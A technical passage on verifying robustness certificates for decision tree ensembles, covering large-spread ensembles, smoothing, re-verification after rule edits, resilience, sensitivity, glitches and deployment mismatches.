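| Boosted trees with robust splits | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.24–14 s |

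Andriushchenko and Hein's stumps had the highest verified accuracy on three datasets and tied for it on a fourth. Groot was close behind on most datasets and trained in seconds. On the card-fraud data, the stumps took 47 minutes to reach a verified accuracy of 0.78, while Groot reached 0.76 in 2.5 seconds. Gerlach and colleagues therefore consider Groot and the forest with robust splits the most efficient choices.

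Robust training reduced clean accuracy only slightly here. Groot matched or beat the ordinary forest on five datasets and was three percentage points less accurate on German credit. On the wine, German credit and income data, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness did about as well as the specialized methods. An owner who wants to retrain could try this tuning first.

The card-fraud result calls for some caution. The ball size was chosen so that attacks would defeat about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the ordinary forest in the table fell from a clean accuracy of 0.77 to a verified accuracy of 0.10. The effect of an attack of a given size probably depends strongly on the forest's tuning. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the larger class, and they suspect this happened in some runs with ordinary boosted trees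 on these data.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Verification is hard because an attack on one tree can get in the way of an attack on another, as with T1 and T3. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* defines a class of ensembles in which this can't happen. An ensemble is large-spread for perturbations of size k if, for every feature and every pair of thresholds v and v′ on that feature in two different trees,

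|v − v′| > 2k.

Thresholds within the same tree may be as close as they like.

A perturbation of size k can move a feature anywhere between xᵢ − k and xᵢ + k. This interval has length 2k, so it can't contain thresholds from two different trees. Each feature can therefore affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees use different features, so an attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

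For a majority-vote forest with an odd number of trees, the simple check from the previous section is therefore exact for L-infinity balls. If the ball reaches only leaves with the correct label in more than half of the trees, the forest is robust and correct at this input; otherwise, an attack exists.

For other distances, such as the sum of all changes, the changes used to attack different trees count toward one shared limit. The check finds the smallest change that makes each tree predict wrongly, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and adds up the smallest changes until they cover a majority of the trees. With N nodes and m trees, this takes time at most proportional to N + m log m. A forest of 101 trees with 32 leaves each has 6,363 nodes, so the check takes several thousand steps.

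In the example forest, the thresholds of T1 and T3 on f1 are 0.3 apart, so the forest is large-spread only for k below 0.15. It therefore fails the check for the ball of size 0.25 around (0.3, 0.3), although it is robust there. If T1's threshold were 0.8, the gap would be 0.6, and the check would be exact for this ball size.

### Boosted ensembles and the cost in accuracy

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to summed scores. Verification still takes polynomial time for L-infinity balls, because an attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at once, so the sum of these worst scores is the exact minimum. The bound that Andriushchenko and Hein use in training would therefore be exact on such an ensemble.

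For other distances, verifying robustness is NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles. In a majority vote, every tree counts equally, so an attacker can target those that need the smallest perturbations. Trees in a boosted ensemble also differ in how much they can change the total score. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, an input reaches a leaf with score 0.2. Changing one feature by 1 raises the score to 0.3, and changing another by 5 raises it to 0.8. The better change depends on the remaining perturbation budget and the other trees. Calzavara and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast in practice, and their verification was up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on standard boosted ensembles.

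Training has to enforce the condition. For voting forests, the algorithm grows an ordinary ensemble and then prunes it until the thresholds are far enough apart. For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues extended the boosting library LightGBM.

The forests were more robust than ordinary ones on four public datasets. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports an "acceptable loss of accuracy" for them, and Calzavara and colleagues likewise describe their boosted ensembles as accurate enough for practical use. These are the designers' own judgments, and how much accuracy a user can give up depends on the application.

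The definition restricts the ensemble only mildly when perturbations are small or the data has many features, but severely when perturbations are large and features are few. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and k = 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use that feature. With ten such features, at most 50 trees can contain any splits, and reaching 50 requires each tree to use only one feature. With k = 0.01, up to 50 trees can share each feature.

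### Why a rule edit breaks the condition

The white-box edit for the rule

f2 ∈ (0.40, 0.45] ⇒ B

puts thresholds at 0.40 and 0.45 into both T1 and T2. The distance between equal thresholds in two trees is 0, which is not greater than 2k for any k. The ensemble is therefore no longer large-spread for any ball size, however small.

After such an edit, the certificates from the simple check remain valid, but inputs that fail the check may still be robust, so the owner needs a general verifier for them.

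Moving the new thresholds apart doesn't help much. With k = 0.05, a second tree's strip would have to start below 0.30 and end above 0.55, so it would be more than five times as wide as the rule's. Partial rules could give each tree a different feature, but in a forest of 101 trees, editing a majority would require a rule with at least 51 features. In most realistic cases, then, a forest can't have a large spread if a majority of its trees are rewritten.

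In a boosted ensemble, an editor can write the whole rule into one tree and give its new leaf a large score. The ensemble stays large-spread if the new thresholds are more than 2k away from the other trees' thresholds on the same features. Relabeling leaves or changing their scores always preserves this condition, because neither adds a threshold. Retraining can restore the condition by enforcing it again, but pruning may remove the tests that implement the rule, so the owner then has to check whether the rule survived.

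### Smoothing stump ensembles

Smoothing, another way to get certificates, adds random noise to the input and returns the label that the ensemble gives most often. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of the noisy inputs only slightly, so a label with a large enough lead remains the most frequent.

If the noise is independent across features, one can calculate the label probabilities for stumps exactly instead of estimating them by sampling, as most models require. The outputs of the stumps that test a given feature have a short list of possible sums, each with a known probability. Combining these lists feature by feature gives the distribution of the total.

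At the point (0.3, 0.3), we add noise to each feature, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4. The example forest then returns B only if f2 exceeds 0.6, which has probability 0.125, and f1 is either above 0.5 or at most 0.2, which has probability 0.625. The probability of B is therefore about 0.078. Shifting one feature by s changes the probability of any outcome by at most s/0.8. To raise the probability of B to 0.5, the changes to the two features would have to add up to at least 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.078), or about 0.34. This certifies the label A throughout the L-infinity ball of radius 0.16.

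The certificate applies to the smoothed forest, which may label some inputs differently from the original forest. The certificate also works better for some distance measures than for others. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison with neural networks because it was competitive only for small L-infinity balls.

Smoothing can also cancel an edit. Suppose T1 and T2 contain the rule for the strip (0.40, 0.45]. At (0.3, 0.425), in the middle of the strip, the edited forest returns B, as the rule requires. With the same noise as before, f2 stays inside the strip with a probability of only 0.06, and the total probability of B is 0.24, so the smoothed forest returns A and breaks the rule. To get B at this point, the noise would have to stay below 0.05 in each direction, and the same calculation could then never certify a total change of 0.05 or more. The exact calculation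 for stumps also no longer applies to T1, because the edited tree tests two features and is not a stump.

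## Checking an edited ensemble again, and what a local certificate leaves out

Some of an ensemble's certificates still hold after an edit. Two rules identify many of these without rerunning the verifier, so the owner has fewer inputs to check again.

### When an old certificate still holds

Let D be the set of inputs at which at least one tree gives a different output after the edit. An old certificate for Ball(x, ε) still holds if the ball contains no point of D (the region rule). In that case, each tree returns the same output as before at every input in the ball, so the ensemble returns its old label. The old certificate proved that this label is the same throughout the ball.

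D lies inside the boxes of the new leaves after a white-box edit, and is the leaf's own box when a leaf is relabeled or rescored. The check therefore only compares intervals.

In the example forest, take the one-feature edit again, which makes T1 and T2 vote B for f2 in (0.40, 0.45]. Here D is that strip. Suppose the owner had certified three inputs for a ball of size 0.25:

| Input | Range of f2 in the ball | Meets the strip? | r* before | r* after |
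|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | −0.15 to 0.35 | no | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.05 to 0.55 | yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.65 to 1.15 | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The certificates at (0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9) still hold. The one at (0.3, 0.3) fails because the label is now B at (0.3, 0.42). At (0.3, 0.1), the certificate holds even though r* has dropped from 0.50 to 0.30, so a certificate that still holds doesn't show that r* is unchanged. To know that, the owner has to compare the old r* with the distance from x to D. If D is further away than the old r*, the nearest change of label is still where it was.

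A ball can also meet D without losing its certificate, because the old label may have had votes to spare. Let m be a proven lower limit on the margin of the certified label over the whole ball, and let cₖ be the most by which the edit to tree k lowers that margin anywhere in the ball. The margin rule is that the certificate holds if

m > Σₖ cₖ.

At any input in the ball, the old margin was at least m and the edits reduce it by at most Σₖ cₖ in total, so the new margin is above zero and the label does not change.

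With two classes and majority voting, cₖ is 2 for a tree that can switch its vote in the ball and 0 for any other. Take x = (0.3, 0.35) with a ball of size 0.09. All three trees of the original forest vote A there, so m = 3. The split version of the two-feature rule changes T1 in part of this ball but doesn't change T2 or T3 anywhere in it. The total change is 2, so A still wins by at least one vote.

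For summed scores with two classes, cₖ is the largest change in the tree's score. The boosted version of the payment ensemble gives a score of −1.3 throughout the ball of size 1 around (5, 4). An edit that raises one leaf by 0.5 and a leaf in another tree by 0.6 raises the score by at most 1.1, so it can't cause any payment in that ball to be classified as fraudulent.

The margin rule needs m, which many verification runs don't save. A tool that returns only "yes" doesn't provide m, but the clique method and Veritas compute a bound on the score that provides it. This bound is worth storing with each certificate. The points that attacks found are also worth storing, because running the edited ensemble once on such a point shows whether its label still differs from that of x.

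Both rules are valid for any edit, but they rarely help after retraining, which can change a tree's output almost anywhere. If retraining regrows every tree in a forest, the total possible change in votes usually exceeds any margin. After retraining, the owner should expect to check every input from scratch.

### The order of checks after an edit

A sensible order of work for a white-box edit is:

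1. Verify the new rule on its whole box, along with any older rules and repairs that the edit could have overwritten.
2. Use the region and margin rules to list the test inputs whose certificates are in doubt.
3. Run the verifier on those inputs, and on any that had no certificate before.
4. Compare r* before and after the edit, input by input.
5. Report certified inputs, changed predictions and "unknown" results as three separate numbers.

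The rule comes first because a failure there means another edit, which would make the rest of the work out of date.

The comparison in step 4 should separate the loss that the rule forces from the loss that the editing method adds. For an input x outside the rule's box K whose label differs from the rule's, any loss beyond that of an exact edit is avoidable:

avoidable loss = min(old r*(x), dist(x, K)) − new r*(x).

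At (0.3, 0.3), r* is 0.10 after either the one-feature edit or the split two-feature edit. The avoidable loss is zero for the one-feature edit but 0.20 for the split edit, which is a reason to redo the split edit. An average over the test set could hide this difference, as well as a few large losses offset by many small gains.

"Unknown" results need a separate count because edits can make verification slower. Suppose that 1,000 inputs had certificates before an edit. Afterwards, the verifier certifies 940, finds a changed prediction for 25 and runs out of time on 35. Verified accuracy on these inputs has fallen by 6 percentage points, but the true loss is between 2.5 and 6 points. Similarly, a reported radius may drop from an exact 0.30 to a lower bound of 0.22 only because the verifier needed more time for the deeper trees.

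### Other test sets that could have been drawn

Even a complete set of results covers only the balls around the chosen test inputs. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, object that the test set is sampled by chance. In their small example, the same tree is robust on 70% of one test set and on 40% of another with nearby points.

Their remedy is a stricter property, resilience. They call a classifier stable on an input if no permitted manipulation changes its prediction, which is local robustness in the sense used here, and robust if the prediction is also correct. With N(x) for the set of inputs that could have been drawn in place of x, the classifier is resilient on x if

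- it is robust on x, and
- it is stable on every z in N(x).

The neighbours only have to be stable, since nobody knows their correct labels.

If the attacker can move an input by up to ε in each feature, and N(x) is the ball of size n around x, then resilience holds exactly when the prediction is correct at x and constant on Ball(x, n + ε). This condition is sufficient because the larger ball contains the ball of size ε around each neighbour. It is also necessary. Any neighbour can be reached from x in steps no longer than ε, and stability at each point along the way keeps the label the same at the next. Stability at the neighbour then gives the same label to every point within ε of it. An owner who knows r* can therefore use it to check resilience. After the one-feature edit, (0.3, 0.1) has an r* of 0.30, so if A is its correct label, it is resilient to perturbations of 0.25 for neighbours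 up to 0.05 away.

There is no such shortcut for other kinds of attacker, so Calzavara and colleagues search the whole input space for unstable parts, without using test data. For each tree, they collect pairs of boxes where an attacker can move an input from the first box into the second and may change the tree's label. They then check each pair against the full ensemble. A pair is harmless if the ensemble gives the same label everywhere in both boxes. If the possible labels differ but overlap, the method splits the pair into smaller ones and tries again. Stopping early is safe because every remaining pair counts as unstable.

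In their experiments, robustness could depend heavily on the choice of test set, and measuring resilience revealed models that had been robust only by luck. After an edit, a deployed system can also use the map of unstable regions to return "no reliable prediction" for any input that falls in one of them, for example beside a newly inserted strip.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

Resilience still starts from test inputs, whereas sensitivity covers every possible input. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features F if there are two inputs that differ only in F, by any amount, and get different labels. If F contains only a person's sex, such a pair is a direct case of unequal treatment.

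A pair of inputs that barely crosses the boundary is less worrying than one that goes from near-certain approval to near-certain refusal. A stricter form of the definition therefore adds a gap p and requires the model to give one input a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p.

Deciding whether there is any input at which changing given features flips the prediction is NP-hard, even for one feature and an ensemble of stumps. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, although for stumps the smallest perturbation around a given input is easy to compute. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to k. Each integer u becomes a stump that adds u to the score if its own yes-or-no feature is on and 0 otherwise. One more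 stump, on the feature under test, adds −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Switching that feature changes the sign of the total exactly when the integers whose features are on add up to k. The total is easy to compute for a known input, but here the solver must also find the input.

Ahmad and colleagues translate the question into constraints on true-or-false variables with whole-number weights, using two copies of the ensemble, one for each input. They multiply the leaf scores by a precision factor and round them in the cautious direction, so a "not sensitive" result is always correct, but a reported pair may fall slightly short of the required gap. They tested 13 boosted models with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour per feature. A general SMT encoding timed out on eight of them. Their tool, SensPB, took 15 seconds on average for a handwritten-digit model with 784 features, but about 20 minutes for the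 particle-collision model, where some features still timed out.

The pairs that such a tool finds may be useless as evidence. Varshney and colleagues show two pairs of images from a handwritten digit task. In the first, both images are meaningless blobs, and the model classifies one as a 3 and the other as an 8. In the second, both images look like a 3, but the model classifies one as an 8. Only the second pair points to a weakness that real inputs might trigger.

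They combine two methods to find such pairs. One estimates how common each feature's values are in the data, multiplies these probabilities as if the features were independent, and searches for the most probable pair. The other handles dependence between features. It finds boxes defined by up to three features that contain no data, such as people under 20 with 30 years of employment, and excludes them from the search.

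With both methods, the average distance from the data to the nearest region with such a pair fell from 0.57 to 0.17, and the result was closer to the data than the plain search's in over 86% of comparisons. Varshney and colleagues also made the plain search faster by adding the constraint that the two inputs must reach the same leaf wherever no test on the path uses a feature in F. On 1,103 two-class problems, with up to 800 trees, their tool was about five times as fast as SensPB on average. It finished every problem within an hour, while SensPB timed out on 205.

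A yes-or-no result can miss the effect of an edit, because most ensembles are sensitive to most features somewhere. The example forest is sensitive to f1 both before and after any of the edits discussed so far. Counting the regions shows the difference. With the thresholds of all three versions below, the input space has 16 boxes, and the table gives those from which a change in f1 alone can change the label:

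| Forest | Boxes | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 16 | 40% |
| Two-feature rule, all in T2 | 8 of 16 | 45% |
| Two-feature rule, one part per tree | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The split rule makes f1 decisive everywhere, since T1 and T2 now both vote B whenever f1 exceeds 0.8.

XCount, the counting tool of Naik and colleagues, does this for larger ensembles. It limits how many thresholds the chosen features may cross, rather than how far they may move. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, compared with 721 for the next best method. Where an exact count was available, 99% of its estimates were within 10% of it. But XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and 400 is a small number for a deployed model.

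Naik and colleagues also used the count of sensitive regions to compare models. They trained several models on census data with increasing penalties on complexity, and divided the input space using the thresholds from all of them so that the counts were comparable. The count fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy barely changed. The same procedure would work for comparing an ensemble before and after an edit.

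### Glitches

Suppose that an admissions model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such an oscillation a glitch. It involves three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature i, with x in the middle. The output at x must be higher than at both ends or lower than at both ends, and

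min(|F(x) − F(x⁻)|, |F(x) − F(x⁺)|) / (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) ≥ α.

The largest α that satisfies this is the magnitude of the glitch. A large magnitude means a big swing over a short distance.

A changed prediction near an input is often not a fault, because a decision boundary has to lie somewhere. For one model, Chandra and colleagues examined 258 test inputs that had a changed prediction nearby. For 35 of them, training records with different labels lay in the same ball, so a change was expected. For 137, the nearby records all had the same label, and for 86 there were too few records to tell. A glitch, where the label changes and then changes back, is a narrower sign of trouble.

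Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch of a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The search uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the ensemble, one for each input. All 15 models tested had a glitch of magnitude above 0.001 in at least one feature. That threshold is low, since even a slight oscillation across most of a feature's range can reach it. In one breast-cancer model, however, the predicted risk of malignancy dropped and rose again as a measure of indentations in the cell outline increased slightly, and three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly. Training for robustness reduced the largest glitch in a diabetes model from 0.112 to 0.022, but made almost no difference for web spam.

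A knowledge rule with a narrow interval creates a glitch. In the example forest, after the one-feature edit, the label at f1 = 0.3 changes from A to B at f2 = 0.40 and back to A at 0.45. If A counts as 0 and B as 1, the glitch's magnitude comes arbitrarily close to 1/0.05 = 20. This glitch is correct if the rule is correct, so after an edit the owner should search for glitches outside the rule's box, where partial rules and retraining can create unintended oscillations. The rule's own glitch is still a reason to ask the expert whether the label should change back at 0.45.

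### Changes that a ball describes badly

An L-infinity ball allows every feature to move by up to the same amount, independently of the others, but many realistic changes don't fit that pattern. If a handwritten digit shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a reader, but some pixels go from black to white, so the L-infinity distance is 1. A ball of that size contains every possible image, so no useful certificate for a ball covers the shift. The shift needs a separate check, which for whole-pixel shifts means running the ensemble on each shifted image.

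A rotation has infinitely many possible angles. A verifier can cut the range of angles into short pieces, find each pixel's lowest and highest values in each piece, and check the resulting boxes one by one. These boxes also contain images that no rotation produces, so if a check fails, the verifier may need to use shorter pieces.

The exact answer is easier to get if the features move along a straight line. Each threshold test then changes its outcome at most once, so the line crosses a limited number of cells. Running the ensemble once in each stretch and once at each crossing settles the matter. Take the example forest with the split two-feature rule, and suppose that some physical link makes f1 and f2 rise by the same amount t from (0.3, 0.3):

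| t | Votes of T1, T2, T3 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | A, A, A | A |
| above 0.10, up to 0.15 | B, A, A | A |
| above 0.15, up to 0.20 | A, A, A | A |
| above 0.20, up to 0.30 | B, A, A | A |
| just above 0.30 | B, B, A | B |

The label changes only after a perturbation of 0.30, three times the r* of 0.10. The closer label change requires f1 to fall while f2 rises, which the link rules out.

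Categorical features cause a different problem. Varshney and colleagues, like many practitioners, store each category as a number. If "nurse" is 3, "pilot" is 4 and "teacher" is 12, a ball of size 1 around a nurse includes the pilot but not the teacher, only because of the order of the list. It is better to list the substitutions that make sense and check each one separately, together with a ball for the numerical features. With ten possible values, this takes ten checks.

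The attacker model in *Beyond Robustness* covers some of these cases directly. Each feature has its own interval of permitted changes and its own cost, and the attacker has a total budget. An interval can allow only increases, or no change. The L-infinity ball and a limit on the number of changed features are special cases.

### The verified model and the deployed code

A certificate applies to the mathematical model that the verifier read, but the deployed software may compute something else, for example because of the rounding and ties discussed earlier. An edit adds other possible causes because the new nodes did not come from the training library.

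A local certificate can leave out how the trees combine. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, scikit-learn averages the trees' predicted probabilities. Suppose an editor rewrites 51 of 101 trees and gives each new leaf a probability of 0.9 for B, while the other 50 trees return 0. B wins a majority vote, but its average probability is about 0.45, so the deployed forest breaks the rule.

The test at each node can also differ. In some descriptions of trees, as in the example forest, an input goes left if f ≤ v, while Ahmad et al. and Varshney et al. use f < v for their XGBoost models. Copying the thresholds 0.40 and 0.45 from the first format to the second changes the strip (0.40, 0.45] to [0.40, 0.45). This matters if the data have two decimals, because many records then lie exactly on a threshold.

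Missing values are a third difference. Varshney and colleagues removed incomplete records before training, and a ball contains only complete ones. XGBoost accepts missing values and learns which branch they take at each test. An inserted test has no learned branch for them, so the editor has to choose one. Otherwise, an incomplete record may end up in the new leaf by accident.

A certificate also depends on the steps before and after the model. If the deployed system rescales the features with new minimum and maximum values, a ball of size 0.25 no longer represents the same change in the raw data. If a bank raises an alarm at a fraud probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the decision boundary moves. For a boosted model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the cut-off moves from 0 to ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The margin rule covers this case, because moving the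 cut-off has the same effect as adding 0.85 to every score. The payments in the ball of size 1 around (5, 4) score −1.3, so they are still classified as legitimate, with a margin of 0.45.

The owner should therefore verify the exact file that the deployed system loads, and run both versions on the test set and on inputs at, just below and just above every new threshold. This comparison can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out.
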